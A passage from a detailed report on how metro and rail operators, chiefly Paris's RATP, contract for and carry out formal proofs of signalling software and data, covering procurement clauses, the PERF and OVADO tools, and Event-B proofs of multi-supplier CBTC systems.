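There is less evidence on the Stockholm metro. Prover Technology's press release *Stockholm Metro Licenses Prover iLock for Interlocking System Configuration and Requirement Generation* (2014) announced that SL, which owns the metro's infrastructure, had licensed a tool for writing interlocking requirements. The tool uses a track layout and general signalling principles to generate formal requirements that SL can pass to suppliers. Until then it had been used on Roslagsbanan and Saltsjöbanan, local railways that are not part of the metro. Dmitrieva also lists SL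 among the outside clients for which RATP's software laboratory acted as independent safety assessor.

None of these documents requires a supplier to deliver a proof. They are more consistent with a buyer that commissions proofs and prepares the inputs than with one that makes its suppliers do the proving. A mandate may well exist in an unpublished contract, but the available evidence from the Swedish cases does not refute RATP's reading of the law.

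A buyer can have tools for formal requirements and still lack the expertise to buy well. Hedström, Lindberg-Collin and colleagues (2016), in *Innovationsupphandling och implementering av komplexa signalsystem*, studied SL and the county transport administration that employs its staff, after three large signalling projects had problems with time, budget or function. Participants in their workshop complained that the lowest price always won and that the buyer wanted only proven technology. Two internal reviews had found that the administration, which had licensed a tool for writing formal requirements, had not noticed that it no longer had the expertise to be a good buyer.

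### What the contract can demand

An operator that wants proof can write its demand in several ways. The wordings below are invented:

| Approach | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Name a method | The supplier shall develop the safety-critical software in B. |
| Require a result | For each property in Annex 1, the supplier shall demonstrate that no reachable state of the software violates it. |
| Award points | A bid that offers formal proof of the properties in Annex 1 earns 10 points out of 100. |
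| Require access | The supplier shall give the operator the source code and models of every release, in a documented format. |
| Make acceptance depend on proof | The operator will accept the system only when a valid proof covers every property in Annex 1. |

A requirement that **names a method** is the simplest to write and the easiest to challenge. It also doesn't specify what must be proved. A supplier could develop everything in B, choose invariants so weak that they rule out almost nothing, prove all of them, and still meet the contract. RATP guarded against this on Météor by doing its own critical review of the specifications.

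**Requiring a result** is easier to defend under the directive, which accepts performance requirements if they are precise enough for bidders to know what the contract covers. A formal property is about as precise as a requirement can be. The annex is the weak point, because the supplier has no duty to prove a property that the operator forgot to list. The annex also has to state the environment assumptions. Otherwise, a supplier that cannot prove a property can add an assumption that makes it provable, such as that no contact ever sticks.

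The annex is also likely to need changes once engineers start to formalise it. Hedström and colleagues, drawing on earlier Swedish work, warn that a buyer that has to change its requirements after inviting bids must start the procurement again. An operator could avoid this by putting general properties into the tender, along with a procedure for correcting them and deriving the detailed ones for each station. SL's tool, which generates requirements for a site from general principles, would suit this approach. If a company that helped write the properties then bids, the directive requires the operator to share the relevant information with the other bidders.

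**Awarding points** avoids excluding anyone, but the operator may not realise how little the points are worth. Suppose price counts for 70 points, and each bid earns 70 times the lowest price divided by its own price. One supplier offers software without proof for €100 million and earns the full 70. A rival offers proof for p million, and the two are equal on everything else. The rival wins if

7,000 / p + 10 > 70

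which means that p must be below about €117 million. With 5 points for proof instead of 10, the limit falls to about €108 million. If the proof adds more than that to the price, the operator will buy the unproved system, and its own formula will have made the decision. The points also reward a promise, so the contract has to turn the promise into an obligation.

Requiring access to source code and models lets the operator do the proof itself or hire someone to do it. The directive allows a specification to say whether the supplier must transfer intellectual property rights, so the operator can settle this while it still has competing offers. Access is of little use if the operator's tools cannot read what it receives. Blanc and Ordioni report that RATP's translators for the programming languages C and Ada suit tool-generated code but are hard to use on handwritten code. Trafikverket's drawing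 rules deal with the same problem for relay circuits by specifying the format in advance. The operator also needs engineers who can use the material.

**Making acceptance or payment depend on proof** gives the supplier a strong reason to finish it. But Blanc and Ordioni note that some properties are neither proved nor disproved until engineers add intermediate results to help the proof tool. A contract that covers only success and failure leaves these undecided properties open to dispute. The contract should also say who pays when a counterexample comes from a mistake in the operator's annex.

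The timing of the proof matters even more. Hedström and colleagues point out that signalling is a fraction of a construction project's cost but comes at the end, when little time remains before trains are due to run. An operator that first sees the proof then, with the line finished and the opening date public, has a strong incentive to accept excuses. RATP tolerated a year's delay on SACEM, but it was also the certifier then. According to Blanc and Ordioni, RATP's own assessment also comes late, between the supplier's validation and commissioning. An operator that makes acceptance depend on proof would do better to ask for a first proof of an early version and tie part of the payment to it.

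The most defensible approach probably combines a required result, access to the code and models, and an acceptance rule that covers undecided properties. With a required result, every bidder knows what to price. Access lets the operator check the claim and repeat the proof after a change, and the acceptance rule prevents the supplier from handing over the system and leaving the proof for later. The operator could then award bidders points for proving more than the minimum.

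### A contract that could last until 2064

A proof requirement has to hold for the whole contract, which can last decades. *Poste d'Aiguillage Informatique pour Voies de Service (PAI-VS)* (2026), a notice published on 9 April by SNCF Réseau, which manages France's national rail network, invites suppliers to compete to develop and install a new generation of computer interlockings for yards and sidings. SNCF Réseau estimates that the contract will start in March 2027 and last 37 years, including an optional 32 years of maintenance, which presumably leaves five for development and installation. It justifies a term longer than eight years by the need to develop a special product and then operate it stably and continuously.

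The procedure is a competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with selected candidates before they submit final bids. This suits a proof requirement because the buyer can find out what each candidate can prove, and correct its list of properties, before anyone commits to a price. The notice also allows variants, which are bids that depart from the buyer's preferred solution but meet its minimum requirements. A buyer could make proof of certain properties a minimum requirement and let bidders choose the method.

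Outsiders will not be able to tell whether SNCF Réseau does any of this. The notice does not mention formal proof. SNCF Réseau restricts access to some procurement documents to protect sensitive information, requires candidates to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and will discuss the contract conditions with them during the dialogue. There may be good security reasons for this, but the secrecy makes it hard for operators to learn from each other's drafting. Outsiders know RATP's clause only because its engineers put it in conference papers and slides.

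The length of the contract is another reason not to name a tool. Bonvoisin reports that the programs RATP had written to check the data for SACEM and Météor became very difficult to maintain over the years. An operator that signed a 37-year contract in 1990 would still be bound by it in 2027, but could not have named Atelier B, whose first version appeared in 1994. A list of properties can outlast any particular tool, provided the operator still has the right to see the software and can find someone to prove that it has those properties.

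## Checking a supplier's finished software by proof

Once competition rules stopped RATP from telling suppliers how to write their software, it turned to a posteriori proof. In this approach, a supplier develops a program in its usual way, and someone then proves that the finished program has particular safety properties. The experts on SACEM had done much the same by hand in the 1980s. By the late 2000s, software tools could do most of the work.

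### Lending suppliers a prover

RATP asked Prover Technology to build a suite of such tools, called Prover Certifier. The first trial used an interlocking already in service on metro line 3bis. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008), in *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, proved that the interlocking would not let trains collide or derail. An interlocking program has no variable for a collision, so they first had to turn these two properties into statements about its inputs and outputs. In an example Dmitrieva gives from a RATP interlocking, the program must not command a set of points to move either way while a train occupies the section that contains them.

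Prover Technology also added features that let its proof engine produce certified proofs, which could replace tests as evidence that software met SIL 4. The appeal was saving money, since Behnia and colleagues regarded intensive testing as very expensive, though also very safe based on several decades of evidence. RATP's engineers are usually more critical of testing when they describe the SACEM project.

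According to ter Beek and colleagues, RATP evaluated the tools on line 3bis in 2009 alongside a conventional test campaign. This was a good test of whether proof was workable on a real interlocking, but it told RATP little about whether proof catches more faults than testing, because the interlocking had already passed its tests and was in passenger service.

RATP then provided Prover Certifier to Thales for the interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, and to Ansaldo for the zone controller of line 3. Bonvoisin stresses that neither company had to change how it developed software. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014), a chapter on the Thales work, covers normal operation and degraded modes, in which some equipment has failed.

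The buyer, RATP, supplied the tool, and the supplier ran the proofs. ClearSy helped RATP check the results. In *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems*, ClearSy describes how it assessed the tools, proved some properties itself and checked Thales's proofs for line 1. In 2011 RATP also acquired the knowledge it needed to adapt these interlockings to new sites and validate them without the supplier.

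### How PERF works

From 2010, RATP's own assessors ran proofs on suppliers' software, whatever the suppliers had done themselves. They first used the method, called PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"), on the onboard equipment of line 5 and the CBTC of line 13. RATP assesses every safety-critical system before it enters service on its network. It uses PERF whenever possible, according to *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending the method to software written in B.

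The assessors first translate the supplier's source code into HLL (High Level Language), a modelling language that dates from the Prover Certifier work. Each HLL variable stands for an endless stream of values, one for each cycle of the program. These values are defined by equations, which can be written in any order, unlike the instructions in ordinary code.

*Validation of Formal Models Transformation through Animation* (Halchin, Singh and colleagues, 2019) illustrates translation into HLL with a program that calculates a train's position after it moves a given distance. In the example, the train starts 10 units into segment 1 and moves 30 units, and every segment is 30 units long. The program adds 10 and 30 to get 40. A loop then subtracts the length of a segment and moves on to the next one while the result is more than 30. It runs once and puts the train 10 units into segment 2. HLL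 has no loops, so the translator writes out each pass as a new set of equations with new variables, which give the same position.

A faulty translator could invalidate all the later work. Prover Certifier and the PERF tools therefore contain two different translators and prove that the two resulting models behave identically. This exposes an error in one translator unless the other contains the same error. The proof engine also writes a log of its proof steps, which a separate program checks. Checking the log is much simpler than finding the proof, so the assessors do not have to trust the engine.

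Next they write the safety properties in HLL. These can describe a single software component, a whole piece of equipment or the railway system, and Dmitrieva describes the drawbacks of each choice. Properties of a component need no model of the outside world, but someone must check separately that the component's specification meets the system's needs. High-level properties of an interlocking avoid that check but require a rather complicated model of the trains and track.

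Writing a property can reveal a problem before anyone runs the prover. On line 13, one requirement covered the direction in which a train should move, which according to the specification should be "cab A leading" when the onboard equipment starts up. In a comment in the HLL file, which Dmitrieva reproduces, an engineer notes that the code starts with cab B leading and that the specification of the fixed data does not define the value. The HLL file uses the code's value, which lets the proof continue but also builds that value into the property meant to check the code. This is what worried RATP about the first proof of SACEM. Using the code's value does no harm as long as someone follows up the comment.

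The assessors then add environment assumptions, also in HLL. Without them, the prover may include cases in which a train jumps from one end of the line to the other. The operator can also use the finished list of assumptions to see which conditions it has to maintain for the software to stay safe.

Before the prover can start, another tool breaks the HLL model down into single bits. *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL* (2016) describes this step in S3, a toolset from the French company Systerel that also uses HLL. The resulting low-level language has only streams of true and false values and three operations: negation, implication and equivalence. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the model and the assumptions but violate the property.

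The proof tool can search for violations of a safety property in two ways. In bounded model checking, it starts from the program's initial state and follows every possible run for a fixed number of cycles. Any violation it finds is one the model can reach, but it misses faults that take more cycles to appear. In k-induction, it assumes that the property has held for k cycles in a row, starting from any state, and looks for a way to violate it in the next cycle. If there is none, and the property also holds for the program's first k cycles, then it always holds. These searches can require a lot of computing resources, and RATP's proof servers have a terabyte of memory.

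Each property is proved, false or undecided. In the last two cases the prover returns a counterexample, and an engineer has to find the cause. It may be a dangerous fault in the supplier's software, but it may also be a missing assumption, a badly written property, or a starting state that the program can never reach. When Blanc and Ordioni tried the method on a function that tracks trains, some proofs failed because of typing errors and mistakes in their own translation of the specification.

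If the fault is real, RATP reports it to the supplier, who corrects the program. The assessors never change the code. They translate the new version and rerun the same proofs.

### A worked example

The earlier example of two crossing routes, A and B, shows how this works in HLL. A locked route is reserved for a train and its signal shows green. In HLL, `I` gives a variable's first value, `X` its value in the next cycle, `~` means "not", `&` means "and", and `#` means "or". The supplier's original rules look like this:

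```
I(lockA) := FALSE;    X(lockA) := reqA & ~lockB;
I(lockB) := FALSE;    X(lockB) := reqB & ~lockA;
```

The property to prove is `~(lockA & lockB)`, meaning that the two routes are never locked at the same time. As before, it fails when both requests arrive while both locks are off. The program starts with both locks off, so this can happen in the first cycle, and the fault is real.

The supplier corrects the rule for B:

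```
X(lockB) := reqB & ~lockA & ~reqA;
```

Both routes could now become locked only if `reqA` were true and false in the same cycle, so single-step induction proves the property.

Unfortunately, the correction has introduced a new danger. Suppose a train is on route B when a request for A arrives in cycle 2:

| Cycle | Request for A | Request for B | Train on B | A locked | B locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
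| 1 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The request releases B's lock under the train, and one cycle later A is locked and its signal turns green. The proof is still valid, and only a second property would catch the fault, for instance that if B is locked and a train is on it, B must still be locked in the next cycle. The prover would answer with cycles 2 and 3 of the table. The supplier can then make each route keep its lock while a train is on it:

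```
X(lockA) := (lockA & trainA) # (reqA & ~lockB);
X(lockB) := (lockB & trainB) # (reqB & ~lockA & ~reqA);
```

Both properties now hold, but the operator's main concern is that there are never trains on both routes at once. To prove that, the assessors need an assumption about trains, because otherwise the prover can place a second train on the crossing. They might assume that a train moves onto a route only while that route is locked.

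The prover still returns a counterexample. It starts with a train on B and no lock on B. A request for A arrives, the program locks A, a train enters it, and the trains collide. This is a false alarm, because the program can never reach that starting state. Assuming a longer safe history does not help, since the train could stand on the unlocked route for any number of cycles before the request arrives. The engineer has to add a lemma, or intermediate result, that every route with a train on it is locked. This is easy to prove, because a train already on a route keeps its lock, and by assumption a train that has just arrived found the route locked. Two trains on the crossing would then require two locked routes, which the first property rules out.

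The proof is now complete, but the program is still dangerous. Suppose a train is approaching B's green signal at full speed and can no longer stop in time. Because the train is not on B yet, a request for A releases B's lock, and the train runs onto an unlocked route. The assumption was wrong, and further proving would not reveal this, so someone who knows how trains brake has to notice it.

Dmitrieva shows how RATP dealt with approaching trains in a real interlocking. The first version of the property forbade any command to the points while a train was in the zone before the signal. This was presumably too strict, because it would also have stopped the interlocking from setting a route for a train waiting at a red signal. The revised version counts a train as approaching only if the signal is green or a timer is still running.

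### What RATP found and what it cost

Bonvoisin reports that PERF revealed unsafe bugs every time RATP used it. The suppliers' validation had missed them all, but there was still time to correct them before the systems entered service. On one large project, RATP's engineers put the number of potentially unsafe bugs at 200 or more. On another, PERF found a dangerous bug in onboard equipment 15 days before deployment. The supplier wrote a correction, and RATP proved that it worked and had broken nothing else. The proof took less time than the supplier needed to repeat its tests, and the equipment entered service on schedule.

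In one respect this is better evidence for proof than Météor's clean record, because PERF found faults that another method had missed in the same software. But PERF always came second, and any competent second check might find something, as RATP's own tests did on Météor. A fairer comparison would give the same release to two teams, one with a prover and one with a test rig, and count the faults each found. RATP has not described such an experiment with PERF. "Potentially unsafe" is also a loose category, because another part of the system may still prevent an accident when a component violates one of its properties.

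The costs are also hard to establish. Bonvoisin estimates that a first use of PERF costs about the same as conventional validation, mostly because RATP has to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Later versions are much cheaper to check. He also estimates that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the overall validation workload by roughly 25%, but he does not break this figure down by project or period.

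If both statements are right, the whole saving comes from later versions. Suppose conventional validation takes 100 days of work over a system's life, half of it on the first version. PERF would also need 50 days for the first version, so it would have to halve the work on later versions to save 25 days overall. An operator that expects to change its software often, as RATP did, therefore has a good reason to invest in the tools. An operator that buys a single small system and never changes it may save nothing, though it could still want the proof for safety.

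PERF covers the application software and its data but not the low-level software underneath. It also proves only that bad things never happen. A program that never locked either of the two crossing routes would satisfy every property in the example, even though no train would ever move. The operator therefore still needs to test whether the railway works.

Size is another difficulty, since the SCADE files for line 13 came to about 4.7 million lines, according to Blanc and Ordioni. PERF also could not at first check about half of RATP's other software, which was written in B, because it had no translator for that language. Halchin and colleagues were developing one in 2019. They defined the meaning of B and of the target language in a proof assistant, and used it to show that their translation rules preserve that meaning.

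### Checking the data with OVADO

Configuration data need their own checks. In 2019 a high-speed train near La Milesse, in western France, ran at 165 km/h through a junction with a 100 km/h limit. The French accident investigators responded by recommending how to assess the validation of signalling data, and the recommendation included the use of formal proof tools (Lecomte and Germain, 2026, *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*).

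RATP checks a line's data with a tool called OVADO. Engineers write rules about the data in the mathematical language of B, and the tool evaluates every rule on the data. This is simpler than proving a program correct, because the data are finite and do not change from cycle to cycle, so the check needs no induction. ClearSy first developed OVADO for RATP, which had it redesigned in 2009 to work on any line. In an early test on data from line 13, it checked 125 rules and 400 definitions in five minutes, according to ClearSy's *Data validation in the Railways*.

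Badeau, Lamare and Chappelin (2022), in *Generating and verifying configuration data with OVADO*, give examples of rules that the data for line 6 must satisfy. The speed-limit zones must together cover all the tracks. Where two zones meet, a train may need a distance in which to slow down before entering the slower one, and the data must not give two such distances for the same place. Another kind of rule concerns the data that the supplier loads into each piece of equipment. OVADO recalculates these values from the description of the line and compares them with the supplier's.

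OVADO consists of two tools, built with different technology, that run one after the other. If one has a fault, the other should give a different answer. But both use the same rules, so an error in a rule affects both. RATP's process therefore includes an independent review of the rules and a few tests with data that contain deliberate errors.

This problem became more serious on line 6, where Systerel did the work and used OVADO to generate the equipment data as well as to check them. About 80% of the formal model served both purposes. If the model measured distances wrongly across a set of points, the generated data would contain the wrong distance, and the check would calculate the same wrong distance and accept it. Badeau and colleagues therefore had independent reviewers examine every element of the model against a list of 13 items, including physical units, missing cases and the comparison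 of positions across points. The review added about 10% to the cost of developing the model. Badeau and both colleagues worked for companies involved in the project. They call the approach a success and consider that it still meets SIL 4, but give no figures for the errors that the reviewers found or missed.

*A Correct-by-Construction Checker for Validation of Railway Data*, a talk from January 2026, offers another way to guard against a faulty checker. It presents a program that checks rules on railway data and has a formal proof of its own correctness, which covers everything except the code that reads the data and writes the results. The proof removes much of the need for a second tool, but it doesn't catch errors in the rules themselves. In experiments on fairly complex examples, the program was about as efficient as similar tools without a proof.

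Writing the rules takes skilled people a long time, and ClearSy has started to use a language model for it. In the project that Lecomte and Germain describe, Anthropic's Claude drafted 82 rules for ETCS, the European train control system. A solver evaluates the rules on the data, and engineers review every draft. These checks have caught a scenario that Claude generated in the correct format but with illegal content. Of the 82 rules, 22 come directly from the European specifications. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules there and found that only 43 can be checked with track data alone.

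This division of labour is sensible, but the solver cannot check the most important thing, which is whether the rules are strong enough. If Claude writes a rule that is too weak, some bad data will satisfy it and the solver will report no problem. Only a person who compares the rule with the specification, or a test with the right deliberate error, will reveal the weakness. The results of the human review, which was still in progress in July 2026, will therefore matter more than the number of rules.

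### The laboratory, and what other operators would have to buy

RATP's assessors work in a laboratory called AQL, which is accredited by the French body COFRAC. They check the safety evidence that suppliers provide, and do further analysis wherever they think a supplier's method is weak. Dmitrieva put the laboratory's staff at 30 in 2014, in a company of 55,000. Half were engineers and people with doctorates, and half were technicians. By 2019 the laboratory had 25 people.

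French law requires an independent assessment, but according to Blanc and Ordioni, AQL's assessment is separate and is RATP's own policy. An operator could therefore legally open its lines without such a laboratory. It would then depend on the supplier and an outside assessor, who has no duty to ask for a proof.

A large operator could probably afford thirty people, but AQL never did everything itself. It bought its proof engine and has relied on ClearSy since November 2007. In September 2025 RATP chose ClearSy to validate track data and CBTC parameters, as ClearSy announced in *Safety is not an option* (2025). Ter Beek and colleagues also list Systerel's S3 as being used from 2024 to 2026 to verify RATP's latest relay-based interlockings. Bonvoisin had expected formal proof to be part of the interlockings' safety case by 2019, so even an experienced operator can misjudge its schedule by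 years.

Most of the work has a market, but some of it depends on knowledge that only the operator has:

| Job | Who did it for RATP | Can another operator buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a proof engine | Prover Technology, Systerel | Yes |
| Translating the supplier's code | RATP's own translators and some from outside | Yes, if a translator exists for that language |
| Assessing the tools | AQL with ClearSy | Yes |
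| Writing properties and data rules | AQL, ClearSy, Systerel | Partly |
| Judging assumptions and counterexamples | AQL | Only with help from the operator's own engineers |

The last job is the hardest to hand over. In the example of the two routes, a consultant could have written every property and completed every proof without realising that a train might be too close to the signal to stop. An operator without a laboratory needs at least a few signalling engineers who can read a counterexample and decide whether it could happen on their railway.

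An operator should also check who else its consultants work for. ClearSy has made data-checking tools for Alstom and Thales as well as for RATP, and on line 6 Systerel generated data for a system that Alstom was supplying. Few companies do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but the firm that checks a system should not have helped to build it. One alternative is to hire another operator's laboratory. AQL has assessed software for outside clients, including a transport authority in a large American city and RFF, which then owned the French rail network. For RFF, it proved properties of about 150,000 lines of handwritten code in the trackside computer that signals to trains how far they may run.

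HLL makes it easier to move properties to a different prover because more than one company's tools can read it, though the operator may still have to add lemmas before the proofs succeed in the new prover. The HLL Forum, a group of tool makers and users, has developed the language since 2018, and Systerel has published a proposal for version 4.0, *High Level Language*.

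## Proving that equipment from several suppliers is safe together

PERF checks one supplier's software at a time, so it cannot show that a zone controller from one company will work safely with on-board equipment from another. RATP now buys much of its CBTC as a mix of equipment from different suppliers.

### Why RATP wanted interchangeable equipment

An operator that buys a whole CBTC system from one company may depend on that company for decades. In an invented example, the operator needs on-board equipment for new trains. A rival offers this for €30 million, but the rival's equipment cannot communicate with the existing trackside computers, which would cost another €60 million to replace. The original supplier can charge almost €90 million and still be cheaper. If the rival's equipment worked with the existing computers, the original supplier could charge only about €30 million.

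RATP (2004) announced that Siemens, Technicatome and CSEE (part of the Ansaldo group) would share a €95 million contract for five metro lines. Its stated strategy was to standardise products and diversify suppliers. The programme, then called Ouragan, became Octys (Open Control of Train Interchangeable and Integrated System). Octys is a set of specifications that divides a CBTC system into four parts: the on-board train controller, the zone controller that issues its movement authorities, the communication system between them, and input/output modules. These connect the zone controller to the existing interlocking, which still controls the points.

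According to Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, the specifications are detailed enough for RATP to buy each part from any supplier that complies. Announcements by Siemens Mobility (2025) and Alstom (2026), along with reports in Rail Business Daily (2025) and Railway Pro, show that RATP has mixed suppliers on at least three lines:

| Line | Trackside equipment | On-board equipment |
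|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ansaldo STS | Alstom |
| 8 | Siemens | Alstom |
| 12 | Hitachi Rail | Siemens |

Line 3 could be a more direct test of interchangeability, because Octys is already in service there. RATP's contract with Alstom for three other lines includes an option for Alstom to equip 47 new trains for line 3. Alstom does not list line 3 among the lines it has already equipped, so its equipment would apparently have to work with a trackside system that others installed.

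This gives RATP only limited bargaining power. The companies' announcements for line 8 give no prices, so they do not show how much RATP saves. The contracts in the table also went to only three groups, since Hitachi has taken over Ansaldo STS. A common specification can keep existing suppliers competing, but it does not create new ones. RATP also does not mix suppliers on every line. In August 2025 it chose Siemens Mobility to make line 13 driverless with the CBTC system Siemens already had in service on lines 1, 4 and 14.

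### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

A supplier that provides a complete system has to make sure its parts are safe together. Under Octys, RATP decides how to divide the work, so it has to deal with any error in that division. Déharbe and colleagues point out that every part could meet its Octys requirements while the whole system remained unsafe, and that RATP, as integrator, would then probably be responsible. On line 8, RATP has given Alstom the overall coordination of the automatic driving system, but the equipment still has to follow RATP's specifications.

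Bonvoisin adds that interchangeability and "industrial ownership issues" make it very difficult to guarantee a complete safety demonstration. RATP therefore hired ClearSy to prove that equipment would be safe together if it met the Octys specifications. The project began in April 2016, about six years after the first Octys equipment entered service.

### Finding the reason why trains cannot collide

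ClearSy had to prove that trains could not collide, derail on points that were not locked for them, or exceed their speed limits. It used Event-B, which is related to the B method but is designed for reasoning about whole systems instead of developing programs. An Event-B model describes the state of the railway and the events that can change it, such as a train moving or the interlocking releasing a route. Engineers prove an invariant by induction over these events, just as they prove one for a program by induction over its cycles.

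The central invariant is about protection zones. A train's protection zone is a stretch of track that its own brakes can keep it inside, as long as nothing else on the track changes. At every moment, three things must be true:

- Each train will stay inside its zone under its own braking.
- No two zones overlap.
- All points inside a zone are locked.

If these always hold, trains cannot collide or derail on unlocked points. *New York Metro Flushing line* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) explains that ClearSy had used the same idea in New York. The invariant has to mention braking. Otherwise, two trains could collide at the border between their zones and still satisfy it, because neither had left its zone.

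The engineers then have to consider everything that can change a zone. Extending it forwards is safe if the extra track is free and its points are locked. Shortening it at the front is harder to do safely, because the train may be going too fast to stop before the new limit.

ClearSy's engineers work out why a property holds by trying to break it. They invent scenarios that might lead to a collision and ask the designers why these cannot happen. They write the answer as an argument in ordinary language, then translate it into Event-B. Déharbe and colleagues found that the reasoning was far from complete until they had written and proved the models, which sometimes exposed a case they had missed.

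Every argument rests on assumptions, which ClearSy calls hypotheses. Some were already requirements in the Octys documents. Others were shared but unwritten assumptions that an expert had to confirm, and the rest needed their own proofs. For each hypothesis, the engineers described an accident that could happen if it were false. They also removed hypotheses from the model to check that the proof was impossible without them.

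The engineers also made two checks on the documents. They read all of them for any function that might bypass the mechanisms they had proved, and they looked for requirements marked as safety-critical that the proof had not used. Such a requirement might be unnecessary, but it might also mean that the engineers had overlooked a danger.

ClearSy assumed that the old interlockings were safe before RATP added Octys, and proved that each Octys function kept them safe. It did not model the interlockings, so the proof does not depend on their design, but somebody still has to justify the assumption.

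### A hypothesis that no supplier can check alone

A track circuit is an electrical circuit in the rails that detects a train on one section of track. The interlocking keeps points locked while the section containing them is occupied. A broken track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but delays trains. Octys therefore has a backup function in which the zone controller also locates the trains. The interlocking treats a section as free if either the track circuit or the zone controller reports it free.

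As a side effect, when a train enters a section, the interlocking registers the section as occupied only once both sources agree. A track circuit takes about 200 milliseconds to report a train, and the zone controller takes longer. If the delay were long enough, a train could cross a whole section before the interlocking registered it there, and the interlocking might release the points ahead of the train.

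To rule this out, each section must register as occupied before the previous one registers as free. In a simplified version of the proof by Déharbe and colleagues, the front of the train enters the new section at time E, and its rear leaves the old one at time L. The new section registers as occupied by E + Tmax at the latest, where Tmax is the longest reporting delay. The old section registers as free at L + Tmin at the earliest, where Tmin is the shortest delay before it can do so. The order is therefore safe if

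E + Tmax ≤ L + Tmin, or Tmax − Tmin ≤ L − E

The sections adjoin, so L − E is the time the train takes to travel its own length. This time is shortest for a short, fast train, which gives the hypothesis:

Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum train speed

For example, a 75-metre train at 70 km/h takes about 3.9 seconds to travel its own length, so the two delays may differ by up to that much. A 15-metre maintenance vehicle at the same speed would reduce the limit to about 0.8 seconds.

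Déharbe and colleagues confirmed that the actual values in Octys satisfy the hypothesis, although the documents stated neither the hypothesis nor the reasoning behind it. Such a hypothesis is easy to misstate in words. In their own paper, the sentence that introduces the formula reverses the inequality, but the formula is correct.

The longest delay depends on the zone controller, the input/output modules and the communication between them, and RATP may buy these from different companies. The length and speed of the trains depend on other suppliers and on RATP itself. No supplier can guarantee the hypothesis alone, so RATP has to tell each one how much delay it is allowed to cause.

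### Following a hypothesis to the zone controller's supplier

Other hypotheses concern one supplier. A signal normally turns red once a train has passed it, but it also turns red if someone cancels the route in an emergency. The zone controller receives the signal's new state and the train's position, but the position is a few seconds old and has a margin of error. When the train is close to the signal, the zone controller may be unable to determine why the signal turned red.

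If the train control system ordered a train to brake whenever it was in doubt, trains would make emergency stops in normal service. If it never ordered braking when in doubt, a train could run onto points that the interlocking had released. The system therefore waits for a limited time before ordering the train to brake. After a route is cancelled, the interlocking keeps it locked for a fixed period, and the train must have stopped before that period ends. A train that stops short of the signal is safe. If the train has already passed the signal, the interlocking detects it on the route and keeps the points locked.

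In simplified form, the longest permissible wait is

locking period − message delays − worst-case stopping time

With invented values of 30, 4 and 14 seconds, the zone controller would have to order braking within 12 seconds. Its supplier wants the controller to wait as long as possible, so that the train has time to pass the signal without an unnecessary stop. The proof gives the supplier an exact limit, which helps safety and punctuality.

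RATP could then use PERF to prove that the supplier's code never exceeds this limit. Bonvoisin called this combination the "Grail" of RATP's engineers. The system-level proof would produce requirements for each part, and PERF would show that the software met them. In 2017 Déharbe and colleagues wrote that RATP planned to use the hypotheses in this way but had not yet done so.

### What the Octys proof needed and what it found

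ClearSy began the work with three people and later had five engineers on it, some part-time. They worked mainly from about a dozen documents and met every month with RATP's experts and Siemens, which contributed its detailed knowledge of Octys. For each property, the team wrote a document that a railway engineer could follow without knowing Event-B.

The project was due to finish by the end of 2017 and was still incomplete when Déharbe and colleagues described it that October. In May 2021 ClearSy (2021) announced that it had proved the safety of Octys and that the work had completed some points of the specification. The announcement did not list these points or mention a flaw that could have caused an accident. The missing hypothesis about track circuits was a gap in the documents, but in that case the system was already safe. The public evidence for the proof's value is therefore weaker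 than for PERF, where RATP reported dangerous faults in suppliers' software.

### New York's two proofs

New York City Transit had already bought proofs of this kind. In 2010 it hired Thales to design and install CBTC on line 7, the Flushing line. *System level formal (proof based) verification for the CBTC of New York's line 7*, a project description by ClearSy, credits New York City Transit with the decision to obtain a mathematical guarantee of safety. ClearSy worked on the proof from November 2010 to December 2012 and spent several person-years on it. Half the effort went into finding the reasoning, a third into modelling and proving it, and a sixth into writing and checking the results.

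Thales, which was still adapting its design, gave ClearSy detailed documents on matters such as how the on-board computer measures speed when wheels slip. ClearSy, Thales and New York City Transit held about four hours of teleconferences every two weeks. The proof covered the algorithms but not the program code or the relay circuits of the interlocking.

One problem appeared only in the final proof phase. In very specific cases, a train that initially rolled backwards while its motors were still cutting out could invalidate the calculation of its braking distance. The real slopes on the line were probably too gentle for this to happen, but nobody had checked.

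ClearSy then reused its models for New York's Interoperability Interface Specifications, which, like Octys, are meant to let different suppliers' equipment work together. That project ran from November 2013 to July 2015 and took less than half the effort of the first. It was harder in one respect, because ClearSy could not rely on any particular supplier's internal design. ClearSy therefore wrote documents for suppliers specifying which properties their equipment had to guarantee, and under what conditions.

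Duggan of Siemens listed New York City Transit among the buyers whose contracts require formal proof, but ClearSy's accounts do not mention a clause requiring proof from Thales. They describe proofs that the buyer's side commissioned separately. ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the independent safety assessor for both projects, chose ClearSy for the second. New York City Transit did have requirements for its suppliers' safety evidence. Railway Age's *NYCT's Sofia Georgiadis* reports that an engineer at the agency wrote guidelines for contractors' safety cases and managed a contract with an independent assessor.

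Commissioning the proof separately kept the people who did it independent of the supplier, but they still needed Thales's help. None of these accounts states whether the contract required Thales to give it. An operator that wants to copy New York should therefore extend the contract's access clause to cover design documents and the designers.

### Unchecked hypotheses, trade secrets and ageing proofs

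Because the proof depends on its hypotheses, the main result of the Flushing project was a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which explains each hypothesis and names the kind of expert who can confirm it. ClearSy now describes a second phase of its method, in which the hypotheses are checked against the suppliers' equipment and the operating procedures. It has not published the results of this phase for Paris or New York.

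The checks can be subtle. Two hypotheses might be that a driver can see a signal until the train passes it, and that the interlocking detects the train as soon as it has passed. Sabatier and Burdy point out that both are slightly wrong, because a driver may lose sight of the signal just before reaching it and the track circuit may begin just after it. If a train stops in that gap and someone cancels the route, the driver cannot see the signal turn red and the interlocking does not detect the train on the route.

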